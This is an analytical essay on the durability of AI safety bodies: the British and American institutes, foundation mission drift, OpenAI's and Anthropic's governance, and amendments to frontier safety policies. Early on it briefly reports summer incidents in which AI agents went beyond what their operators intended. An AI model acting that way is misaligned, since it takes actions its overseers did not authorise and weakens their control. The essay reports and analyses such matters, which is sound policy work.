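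Before the move, the institute's website listed funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Both figures seem to have held. ABC News reported in November that the American office had about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, or a little over £60 million. In October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, still spoke of over a hundred technical experts.

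#### Close to the prime minister

The British move is a small test of the argument Americans are having about the White House. So far the institute is still being heard. In a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister relied on the institute's published finding that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He also told MPs about several incidents over the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. The institute was one of the organisations that had reported such an incident.

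Ministers gave the institute more to do in the same autumn as that admission, although in Carpenter and Lewis's theory such visible trouble leads politicians to close agencies. The institute is to help shape technical standards (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). It is also working with the cyber security agency on how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

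On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to Burnham. The Prime Minister's Office's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) made the four-page letter public the next day. Its message was that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to control it, according to BriefTea's *Burnham pushes 2027 AI safety deal after DWP cyber attack*, a digest of a BBC report. On the day of publication Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and called on other countries to rally behind that principle, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). (The institute's own web page for de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, still placed it in the abolished department.)

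A published warning is much better evidence of independence than an unpublished one, but this warning suited a prime minister who wanted an international agreement on AI. A finding that embarrasses the government would be a harder test, and there is no public example of one since the move.

MPs have found it harder to get a meeting with the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), which scrutinises the business department, first asked for one in July. After almost two months without confirmation, it wrote to de Zoete on 7 September, the same day as the minister's statement, asking him to arrange the meeting urgently. The delay may simply be due to the reorganisation, which also began in July.

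#### No power to insist

The institute's main weakness, which predates these changes, is that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned only after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). During that time the institute could not count on doing the work it is best known for, even though no British minister had cut its budget or changed its tasks.

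In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee of MPs, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of such powers among the gaps in British law. Narayan came close to the same point in his October speech, when he compared the present with 1833. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until the government created a factory inspectorate, at first with four inspectors. The comparison is apt except that, unlike the institute, those inspectors could enter a mill without its owner's consent and make rules with the force of law.

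Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should depend less on early access to models. They suggest it help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, partly through Inspect, its free testing software. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, as do independent evaluators in the United States and elsewhere. This plan could help protect the institute from closure, because many outsiders would have a stake in its survival. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that it goes beyond the institute's present remit and would need a deliberate political decision. An institute that is helping to build an industry might also find it harder to report that the industry's checks don't work.

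### The other institutes and their network

Other countries quickly followed Britain's example, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten of them. Most governments put theirs inside existing organisations. Japan opened an institute within its Information-technology Promotion Agency in February 2024. Singapore gave the role to its Digital Trust Centre, which was set up in 2022 with S$50 million. Korea opened its institute inside a state electronics laboratory in November 2024. Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years, a small sum, but one that did not need a new decision every year.

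The EU's AI Office, which began work in 2024 with €46.5 million, differs from the other institutes. It enforces the EU's AI Act, and CFG argued that it was not really a safety institute, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, had designed it for another purpose and only later given it a safety institute's duties. More than 104 days after its launch, the office still had no chief scientist and no head for its safety unit. The British taskforce had hired several leading researchers by the same point after its own launch.

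Few of these bodies have a basis in statute. The institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada do not, although the American one is part of NIST, which does, and American legislators have proposed a law for the institute itself. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to run a safety institute but does not require it. A Commission decision created the EU office, and the AI Act gives it tasks. However, the Act defines the office as a function of the Commission, so the Commission could reorganize it as long as someone still enforced the law.

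In 2024 the institutes formed an international network, whose members had agreed in Seoul to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the network's methods but leaves out its aim. This may have made it easier for the American office to stay, given its own change of name six months earlier, but it also commits the members to less. Australia, however, named its new institute the AI Safety Institute, and in May 2026 the British institute agreed to share research findings with it.

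### Sorting the changes

None of these changes abolished an institute. The table sorts them by the other ways a body can end or lose its purpose.

| Change | Date | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| British taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Replacement, with staff, work and chair carried over |
| British institute takes the name "Security" | February 2025 | New name, with a slight narrowing of purpose |
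| American institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 | Partial change of purpose |
| International network drops "Safety" | December 2025 | New name, with a vaguer purpose |
| Britain abolishes the parent department | July 2026 | Replacement of the department; the institute only moves |
| American office stops publishing | by August 2026 | Partial loss of function |
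| Developers withhold new models from the British institute | September–October 2026 | Loss of function, reversed after 17 days |
| American office takes the name "Super Intelligence" | autumn 2026 | New name only |
| American officials asked to report informally to the White House | autumn 2026 | No ending yet, but a possible route to a change of purpose |

Several of these labels are debatable. The halt in publishing is a complete loss of function if the American institute existed mainly to inform the public, but it has lost very little if it existed to inform the government. By Lewis's definition the British institute never ended, because its functions only grew, although its name changed in 2025 and its location in 2026.

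### Whether the new names protected the work

Supporters of the renamings can argue that dropping the word "safety" was a small loss that may have saved the institutes' testing, and they can point to the timing. On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Three days later Britain announced that it would remove the word from its institute's name. Kyle did not cite American politics as a reason, but he specifically said that the institute would not focus on free speech or bias, subjects that American conservatives complained about. His institute depended on the goodwill of American companies. The American office was more exposed, since it worked for the administration that disliked the word.

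The British record fits this account, since the institute still has its funding, researchers and alignment work, and still publishes. The American record fits it for about a year. The office kept testing under its second name, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

But that evaluation also shows what critics mean by narrowing. It compared a rival country's models with American ones, a task the new mandate added. In Britain the narrowing was smaller and mostly concerned bias and discrimination. Testers rarely find harms they haven't been told to look for, so a narrower remit can make AI systems look safer than they are. There are also good reasons to keep security work secret. There is no evidence that the American office stopped publishing for those reasons, but an office can defend silence more easily when its stated concern is national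 security rather than public safety.

The two institutes dropped "Safety" from their names within four months of each other but have since fared very differently, which suggests that the name was not the main factor. The British institute had a promise of funding until 2030 and ministers who quoted its results. The American one had a yearly budget that never grew, and three directors or acting directors in 2026 alone. With only two cases, nobody can say how either would have done under its old name. The British renaming probably helped a little, with modest drawbacks. The American renaming came with a real change of aims and did not save the office's publications. The word "Security" also did not protect the British institute in September 2026, when the White House wanted to see the new models first.

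## How foundations and mission-bound companies change purpose

Ministers changed the safety institutes from outside, by renaming them, moving them or giving them new tasks. Charitable foundations have no minister above them, and usually no voters or shareholders, but they change purpose too. The changes come mostly from within, and the trustees who make them often believe they are being faithful to the founder's wishes. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, both depend on a related arrangement, in which people charged with protecting a mission choose directors of a company that has to make money.

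### How a purpose changes

Founders die, retire or fall out with one another, and what they had in mind when they wrote the founding document goes with them. Most foundation boards then choose their own successors. Trustees pick people they respect, who differ from them a little, and the differences add up. Suppose each generation of trustees differs from the one before by about 10 points on some 100-point scale of opinion, in a random direction. After n generations the typical distance from the founder is

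10 × √n

which comes to 30 points after nine generations, although nobody set out to move. Now add a steady pull of 5 points per generation in one direction, perhaps because the candidates all come from the same profession. After nine generations the pull alone has moved the board 45 points. It overtakes the random drift after the fourth generation, despite being only half as strong at each step.

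The need for money is the most obvious constant pressure on an organisation to change its purpose. If it needs a partner's funds, its staff will tend to propose what the partner wants to pay for. A vague purpose makes this change easy, because the board can reinterpret the words without amending them. A precise purpose is harder to change, but if it becomes impossible to carry out or looks foolish, the trustees may ask a court to change it.

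### The Ford Foundation

Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. Its charter dedicated the money to scientific, educational and charitable purposes, "all for the public welfare". Edsel and Henry died in the 1940s and left the foundation about nine-tenths of the Ford Motor Company, in non-voting shares. These bequests spared the family a very large inheritance tax bill and let the family keep voting control of the company.

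Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, led the foundation at first. He commissioned a study of what it should do, and the 1949 report proposed work on peace, democracy, the economy, education and human behaviour. The foundation began selling its Ford shares in 1956 and had sold them all by 1974. By then it was paying for civil rights litigation and much else that the elder Henry Ford would probably have disliked.

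Henry Ford II resigned as a trustee of the Ford Foundation after 33 years, in a letter he wrote in December 1976, which became public in January 1977. He called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that little of its work reflected this. No member of the Ford family sat on the board again until 2019.

The resignation shows how little influence a dissatisfied heir has once the board has outside members and no longer holds the family's shares. Conservative writers often cite it as proof that foundations betray their donors, but it falls short of that. The foundation never broke its charter, since almost anything can serve the public welfare, and Henry Ford II himself commissioned the report that set its broad aims. The founders had left very little on paper about what they wanted, apart from keeping the company in the family.

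Some donors took Ford's resignation as a warning. John M. Olin, a manufacturer who funded conservative legal and economic scholarship, reportedly had it in mind when he told his trustees to spend all of his foundation's money within a generation. The foundation closed in 2005.

### Cy pres and the Buck Trust

Courts in the English tradition can redirect a charitable gift under a doctrine called cy pres, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". Traditionally, the court must find that the donor's purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal, and that the donor had a general charitable aim beyond that specific purpose. It then chooses a new purpose close to the old one. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), the highest court of Massachusetts redirected a bequest for ending slavery towards educating freed slaves, because the Thirteenth Amendment had already ended slavery.

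The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, loosens the doctrine. It presumes that the donor had a general charitable aim, and it lets a court modify the trust when the original purpose has become wasteful. The limits of "wasteful" are hard to set, because a trustee can nearly always think of a better use for the money.

The Buck Trust litigation was about exactly that, although it came before the code. Beryl Buck, a widow from Marin County, just north of San Francisco, died in 1975. She left about $10 million of shares in a small oil company to help the needy and for other charitable purposes in Marin, which was one of the richest counties in the United States. The San Francisco Foundation administered the gift. Shell bought the company in 1979, which raised the bequest's value to more than $250 million.

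In January 1984 the foundation asked the county's court for permission to spend some of the income in four other counties around the bay, where many more people were poor. It argued that Buck could not have foreseen the windfall and that spending so much in Marin was inefficient. Marin's officials objected, and so did California's attorney general, who supervises charities on the public's behalf. The trial began in February 1986 and ran for months. The foundation gave up that summer and agreed to hand over the trust. In August the judge rejected its argument, holding that cy pres does not apply merely because another plan would do more good. A new Marin Community Foundation took over the money.

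So the purpose survived a determined attempt by its own trustee to change it, although the court also had the trust pay for institutes in Marin whose work, on ageing for example, would benefit people everywhere. Buck had named a county, which left little room for reinterpretation, and people in that county had both a reason to object and the money to hire lawyers. Many charitable purposes have no such defenders. If a gift is "for the benefit of humanity", for example, ordinarily none of its beneficiaries can sue to enforce it.

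Cy pres applies to charitable trusts and restricted gifts. A charity organised as a corporation can often amend its own purposes without it, though the state's attorney general may object to using assets the charity already holds for the new purposes.

### What researchers have counted

The Ford and Buck cases are anecdotes, and writers on philanthropy retell the same few. There seems to be no study that follows a group of foundations from their first year and records when each one departed from its founder's purpose. Such a study would be hard to do because a researcher would first have to decide what each founder's purpose was, and the foundations with the vaguest charters would appear the most faithful.

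The evidence on lifespans is also thin. Famous old foundations such as the Carnegie Corporation (1911) and the Rockefeller Foundation (1913) show little about how long foundations usually last, because they are the ones that survived. In *Perpetuity or Limited Lifespan* (2009), Loren Renz and David Wolcheck surveyed 1,074 American family foundations about their plans and found that 63% expected to exist forever, 12% planned to close and 25% had not decided. The survey measured intentions rather than actual lifespans, and most of the answers came from people who still knew the founder.

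A spend-down foundation, which plans to spend its whole endowment by some date, gives its trustees less time to drift from its purpose. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at Sears, required his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948. Bill Gates announced in 2025 that his foundation would close at the end of 2045. Nobody has shown with numbers whether spend-down foundations stay closer to their purposes than perpetual ones. A fair comparison would be difficult because donors who choose a closing date probably also choose their trustees more carefully.

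#### Hospitals and insurers

Researchers have much better data on nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit companies, because conversion dates are recorded and hospitals' activities are measured. In *Converting Hospitals from Not-for-Profit to For-Profit Status*, David Cutler and Jill Horwitz (2000) counted about 330 conversions among some 5,000 nonprofit hospitals between 1970 and 1995. The average hazard was roughly 0.3% a year, about as low as the closure rate of the federal agencies Kaufman studied, but it rose sharply in the 1990s.

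Karen Joynt and colleagues (2014) compared 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 1.8 percentage points more at the hospitals that converted. The researchers found no difference in death rates or in the share of poor patients treated. These results could mean that legal form matters little, or that the nonprofits had come to behave like businesses long before they converted, and the data can't show which.

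Some nonprofit health insurers raised their prices after becoming for-profit. Leemore Dafny (2019), in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, studied Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans that converted in 11 states. Where the converting plan had a large market share, premiums rose by about 13%, and rivals raised theirs too. The converting plans had apparently used their market power to hold prices down while they were nonprofits. Dafny found no such rise where the converting plan had a small share.

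State officials often decided what the public got out of a conversion. In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and at first maintained that it owed little to charity. After pressure from the state, two new health foundations received more than $3 billion in 1996. In 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner refused to let the insurer CareFirst convert. In conversions like California's, the charitable money survives and grows, but it funds grants, and investors take control of the business.

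### Danish companies with foundations as owners

In Denmark a foundation can own a company outright or hold most of its votes, and some of the country's largest firms, including Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, have such owners. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Steen Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) compared these firms with others and found that the foundations kept their shares longer than other owners did. The companies also replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer.

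About 60% of foundation-owned companies reach the age of 40, compared with about 10% of other companies, according to widely quoted figures from the Danish research. If the hazard rate were constant, it would be 1.3% a year for foundation-owned companies and 5.8% for the others, giving half-lives of 54 and 12 years. The 12-year half-life is close to the roughly ten years that Daepp and colleagues found for listed North American firms.

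Part of the gap probably comes from selection. A founder usually gives a company to a foundation late in life, once the company has succeeded. By then the company may already have survived for thirty years, and the founder's failed ventures never reach a foundation.

Survival of the company is also an easier test than survival of a purpose. Many Danish foundations exist partly to keep their company going, so their mission and business interests usually don't conflict. When they do, the foundation's terms can change. The founder of Carlsberg had required his foundation to hold a majority of the brewery's shares, but in 2007 the foundation changed its charter so that it needed only a quarter of the capital, provided it kept most of the votes. That made it easier to raise money for a takeover. Danish foundations can't make such changes entirely on their own, because a public authority supervises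 them.

Foundations can use their control over companies. In October 2025, seven of Novo Nordisk's independent directors, including the chair, gave up their seats after falling out with the foundation that controls the company. The dispute was about reviving the business, so it is little evidence of how a foundation would fare if it told a profitable company to stop selling something.

### OpenAI

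OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders said they wanted to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In February 2018 Elon Musk, a founder and early funder, left the board. That April OpenAI published a charter declaring that its primary duty was to humanity. In it, OpenAI also promised that if a safety-minded rival came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it.

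The nonprofit raised only about $130 million in donations, but training large models was going to cost billions. In March 2019 it therefore created a capped-profit company under its control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their stake, and any returns above investors' caps would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

OpenAI's nonprofit board formally remained in charge, and on 17 November 2023 it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. He was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust.

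No rule had changed in those four days. The board had the legal right to fire him, but nearly all the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and many of them stood to make money from a share sale then in preparation. Without its researchers, the laboratory would have been of little use to the charity that owned it. The crisis shows that a right to hire and fire gives directors power only to the extent that they can withstand the consequences of using it. It doesn't prove that the directors were defending the mission, since their reasons are still in dispute.

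#### The recapitalisation of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company and leave the nonprofit as a well-funded charity, much as the Californian insurer had done. Former employees and others, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, wrote to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered. They argued that no price could compensate the public for losing control over such a technology. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

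The two officials let a revised plan go ahead on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the owners' financial interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest.

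The attorneys general attached conditions:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can demand changes to a model before release, or stop the release altogether, even where the company's own rules would allow it.
- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them.
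- Within a year at least two of the foundation's directors, one of them the chair of the safety committee, had to be people who did not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to how it is run.

The foundation can therefore still replace the whole board and block a model. It gave up its claim on everything above the profit caps. To see what that was worth, suppose the caps let investors and employees receive K dollars in total, and the business eventually has V dollars to distribute. Under the old terms the nonprofit gets V − K, or nothing if V is less than K. Under the new ones it gets 0.26V. The two are equal when

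V = K / 0.74 ≈ 1.35K

For illustration, suppose K is $1 trillion. If the business distributes $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets nothing under the old terms and $260 billion under the new ones. If it distributes $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The exchange therefore helps the nonprofit if OpenAI does very well, but the nonprofit loses the most if AI makes OpenAI richer than any company before it, which is the case the caps were meant for. The nonprofit also received a right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. That recovers some of the loss, but how much depends on terms that outsiders cannot fully value.

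OpenAI's leaders defend these changes by arguing that the mission needs money. They say a laboratory that lived on donations would have fallen behind years ago and would now have no influence on how anyone builds advanced AI. The restructuring also made the foundation one of the richest charities in history, and it has promised to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks. Critics answer that the nonprofit's purpose was never to be rich. In their view, a series of steps, each with a sensible reason, turned a body free of financial pressure into part-owner of a company under heavy financial pressure. Both accounts fit the facts, but they differ over whether the nonprofit would still block a release that its own fortune depended on, a choice it has not publicly faced.

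When the new structure began, every member of the foundation's board except the chair of the safety committee also sat on the company's board, so nearly the same people would be acting for both sides. The condition about separate directors required only one more foundation director who was not on the company's board.

OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring, according to Fortune (2026), and this change has attracted the most comment since the deal. Fried, a commentator quoted in the article, thought it did not matter much, because the attorneys general still require a focus on safety from the foundation, which keeps its veto on safety matters. He worried more about OpenAI's expected attempt to list on the stock market. If investors objected to the structure, he said, OpenAI might well ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

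Two elected officials accepted the conditions in OpenAI's agreement, and their successors can accept different ones, which is a real weakness. But the agreement is more robust than a company's own promise, because OpenAI would have to ask whoever holds those offices to change the conditions.

Fortune also drew a parallel with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to look after the brand's social mission. In 2022 Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business over the board's objections. The board sued, and the case was settled. The board had formal duties, but Unilever owned the assets. OpenAI's foundation is in a stronger position because it can dismiss the company's directors, a power the Ben & Jerry's board never had.

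### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware law also requires its directors to consider the people its conduct affects.

Directors only have to "balance" these interests, so a director who gives safety a little weight and profit a lot has arguably complied. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. The listing therefore made such a suit much easier to bring, though a shareholder who sues may want less caution. Because Anthropic was never a charity, no attorney general oversees its purpose the way the attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee OpenAI's.

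#### The trust before the listing

Anthropic's safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which dates from 2023. The trustees hold a special share, called Class T, that carries no right to profits but lets them elect directors. Anthropic describes the trust as five people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, whose terms insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Their power grew in stages tied to time and fundraising. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) set out a plan for them to elect one director at first, then two, then three out of five.

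From the start, the 2023 terms let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. This protected investors against trustees who behaved unreasonably, but it also meant that the people the trust was supposed to restrain could remove the restraint. The company and certain long-standing shareholders could go to court to enforce the trust's terms, but the public could not.

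Outsiders could never judge how high that bar was. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter from just before the listing, found no provision letting other shareholders override the trust. Converting the special share into an ordinary one required the trustees' consent. Any means of dismantling the trust must therefore lie in the trust agreement, which was not public.

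By then the trustees had the right to elect four of the seven directors, but one of their directors had resigned in May 2026 and they had still not filled the seat in October. That left three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom it had not, and, as loops points out, the chief executive could break a tie. The trust therefore had no majority on the board for at least five months, although it still had the right to elect one.

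#### What the listing changed

Anthropic filed to sell shares on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion, with a further $26 billion from a private sale. The founders had asked for more control, and in September the company asked its existing shareholders to approve a new class of share for them, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

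According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing American law requires before a public share sale, seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The share carries no right to profits, and new share sales don't dilute it. The seven decide by majority, so four of them can cast the controlling vote, as Wise (2026) worked out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders can't form a majority, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

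The filing also describes the trust as generally able to elect and remove a majority of the board, which is true with a qualification. According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay 2026), the trustees elect three directors outright. They also nominate a fourth, whose vote may break ties, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

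| Who fills the seats | Before the listing (loops) | After the listing (Ortutay) |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4, one of them vacant | 3 |
| The trust, with the committee's consent | none | 1 |
| Common shareholders | 2 | 3, with founders holding 50.1% of the vote |
| Preferred shareholders | 1 | none |

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying TechCrunch, if the committee refuses, it can send the decision to a vote of the company's employees. The same applies if the trustees want to dismiss that director without alleging misconduct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust when the employees side with them.

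In 2023, OpenAI's employees decided the dispute between the board and the chief executive by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote on the most important seat, which at least lets them use their power in an orderly way. Whether this helps the mission depends on how they vote. Staff who joined to make AI safe may back the trustees against a reckless management, but they also own shares, and OpenAI's employees backed the chief executive.

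Going by the charter alone, the listing weakened the trust. The trustees could previously fill a majority of the board on their own, but now they need the agreement of the founders' committee or the employees. An unpublished voting agreement may already have limited the trustees, so the actual loss could be smaller. Anthropic made this change about three years after it created the trust, while it was raising more money than any company had before in a public share sale.

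#### The arguments over Anthropic's structure

Anthropic argues that the stock market is now the main danger to its mission, and that the new structure protects against it. Ordinary shareholders can't elect a director against the founders' wishes, and a hostile buyer can't purchase control. Anthropic describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". According to NPR, chief executive Dario Amodei said as he rang the opening bell on the first day of trading that AI would go far better if people were "obsessed with safety". The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

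The argument is right that founder control protects a company from outside investors, but such control doesn't protect the mission from the founders. The trust was the part of the structure that might have done so. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reports the views of several critics whom The Verge had interviewed. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had no strong hopes for the trust because it has no say in daily decisions. A former employee doubted that it had "any meaningful power". Ann Lipton, a law professor, said that the trustees and founders together hold the power, and that people can either trust them to balance society's interests or not.

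Stavros Gadinis, another law professor, told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the company would have to remove directors, and might not be able to remove a majority. He was more hopeful about disclosure, since a listed company has to answer questions that a private one can ignore. The first disclosures disappointed some people who care about safety, including Mowshowitz, who thought the filing played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Lawyers write such documents to avoid lawsuits, so the tone may reveal little about the founders' intentions. But Anthropic's relations with its early supporters had already soured. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split with the safety movement that helped create the company.

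Nobody outside the company has seen the trustees oppose the founders on anything, so outsiders can't tell how strong the trust is. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

#### When the founders leave

Foundations usually begin to drift from their purpose when their founders leave, and Anthropic has planned for this. Once most of the co-founders have gone, their special share lapses. The board then splits into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile shareholder could not replace it all at once, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. If the trust's own share ever disappeared, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. Mowshowitz expects the trustees to run the company once enough founders have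 left.

The trust would therefore be strongest in its later years, under trustees nobody has chosen yet. Trustees choose their own successors, serve one-year terms, and have turned over quickly. The five original trustees in 2023 included Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who left to join the American AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 only one of them remained, Neil Buddy Shah, a global health specialist who chairs the trust. The other trustees were a former head of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

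## How companies rewrite their own safety policies

Anthropic has to consult the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust before it amends its safety policy, but it doesn't need their consent. The board of directors approves each change. By July 2026, the company had amended the policy eight times in less than three years. The February 2026 amendment ended the policy's best-known promise, to stop building more powerful models if safety measures fell behind.

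Anthropic published this policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its own policy that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

### How a frontier safety policy works

The core of each policy is a rule that if a model crosses a capability threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before training the model further or releasing it. A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a future model might be able to do, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon.

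Anthropic at first sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its 2023 models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Before training one, the company would need security strong enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. It could release one only if experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it.

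A company finds out whether a model has reached a threshold by testing it, and a model can become more capable between tests. Anthropic (2023) therefore designed its tests to trigger early. It aimed for a buffer of six, meaning that a model that just triggered the test would need about six times as much effective computing power to become dangerous. ("Effective" means that better training methods count as well as more hardware.) The company would test again after every fourfold increase. In the worst case a model falls just short of the trigger at one test and grows fourfold before the next. The margin left is then

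buffer / interval = 6 / 4 = 1.5

so the model would still need half as much computing power again to become dangerous. The scheme works as long as the buffer is larger than the interval and the company can estimate both.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" judge whether the risk assessment is good enough to go ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of July 2026) also requires approval from the board and the trust if the case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the same risks anyway. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, top management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In both companies, the people who decide first would also be held responsible for a delayed product.

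### Why companies amend their rules instead of breaking them

Every version of Anthropic's policy has let the company change it. In 2023 the company promised to get the board's approval for any change, consult the trust, and write the change into the policy before acting on it. A promise made with a clause like that holds only until the company publishes a different policy.

A company that finds a rule in its safety policy inconvenient can either break the rule or amend it. Breaking it openly gives critics, employees and perhaps courts a clear violation to point to, while amending it takes a board vote and an update to a web page. A company therefore has little reason to break a rule it could amend first, unless it is careless or in a great hurry.

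Anthropic's first major revision, in October 2024, is a small example of a company changing its rules to fit what it was already doing. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) recorded that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the deadline to six months. The company had also not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, and the new policy dropped that figure. Anthropic disclosed these lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk. It explained, plausibly, that the three-month timetable had pushed teams into running frequent tests when they should have been improving them.

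The amendment clause gives outsiders a dated, public version of the policy to compare with the previous one. They may get no advance warning of a change, because the 2026 policy allows Anthropic to publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

### Anthropic's pause promise

In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build more powerful models sooner than it could meet its safety requirements for them. Anthropic called this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The 2026 policy has no such clause.

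The 2023 text allowed for a "substantial loosening" of the rules, but only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would consult governments before acting and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

Anthropic kept its pause promise in the October 2024 revision but reworded it. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a related promise to define each safety level before training models at the level below. The promise was meant to ensure that it never built a model without knowing what came next, but Anthropic dropped it as needlessly complex. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards for the first time.

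The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The demanding standard, which requires a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, is now one of the recommendations. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

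A duty to delay survives in an appendix, in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that its own risks are contained. Anthropic will then delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

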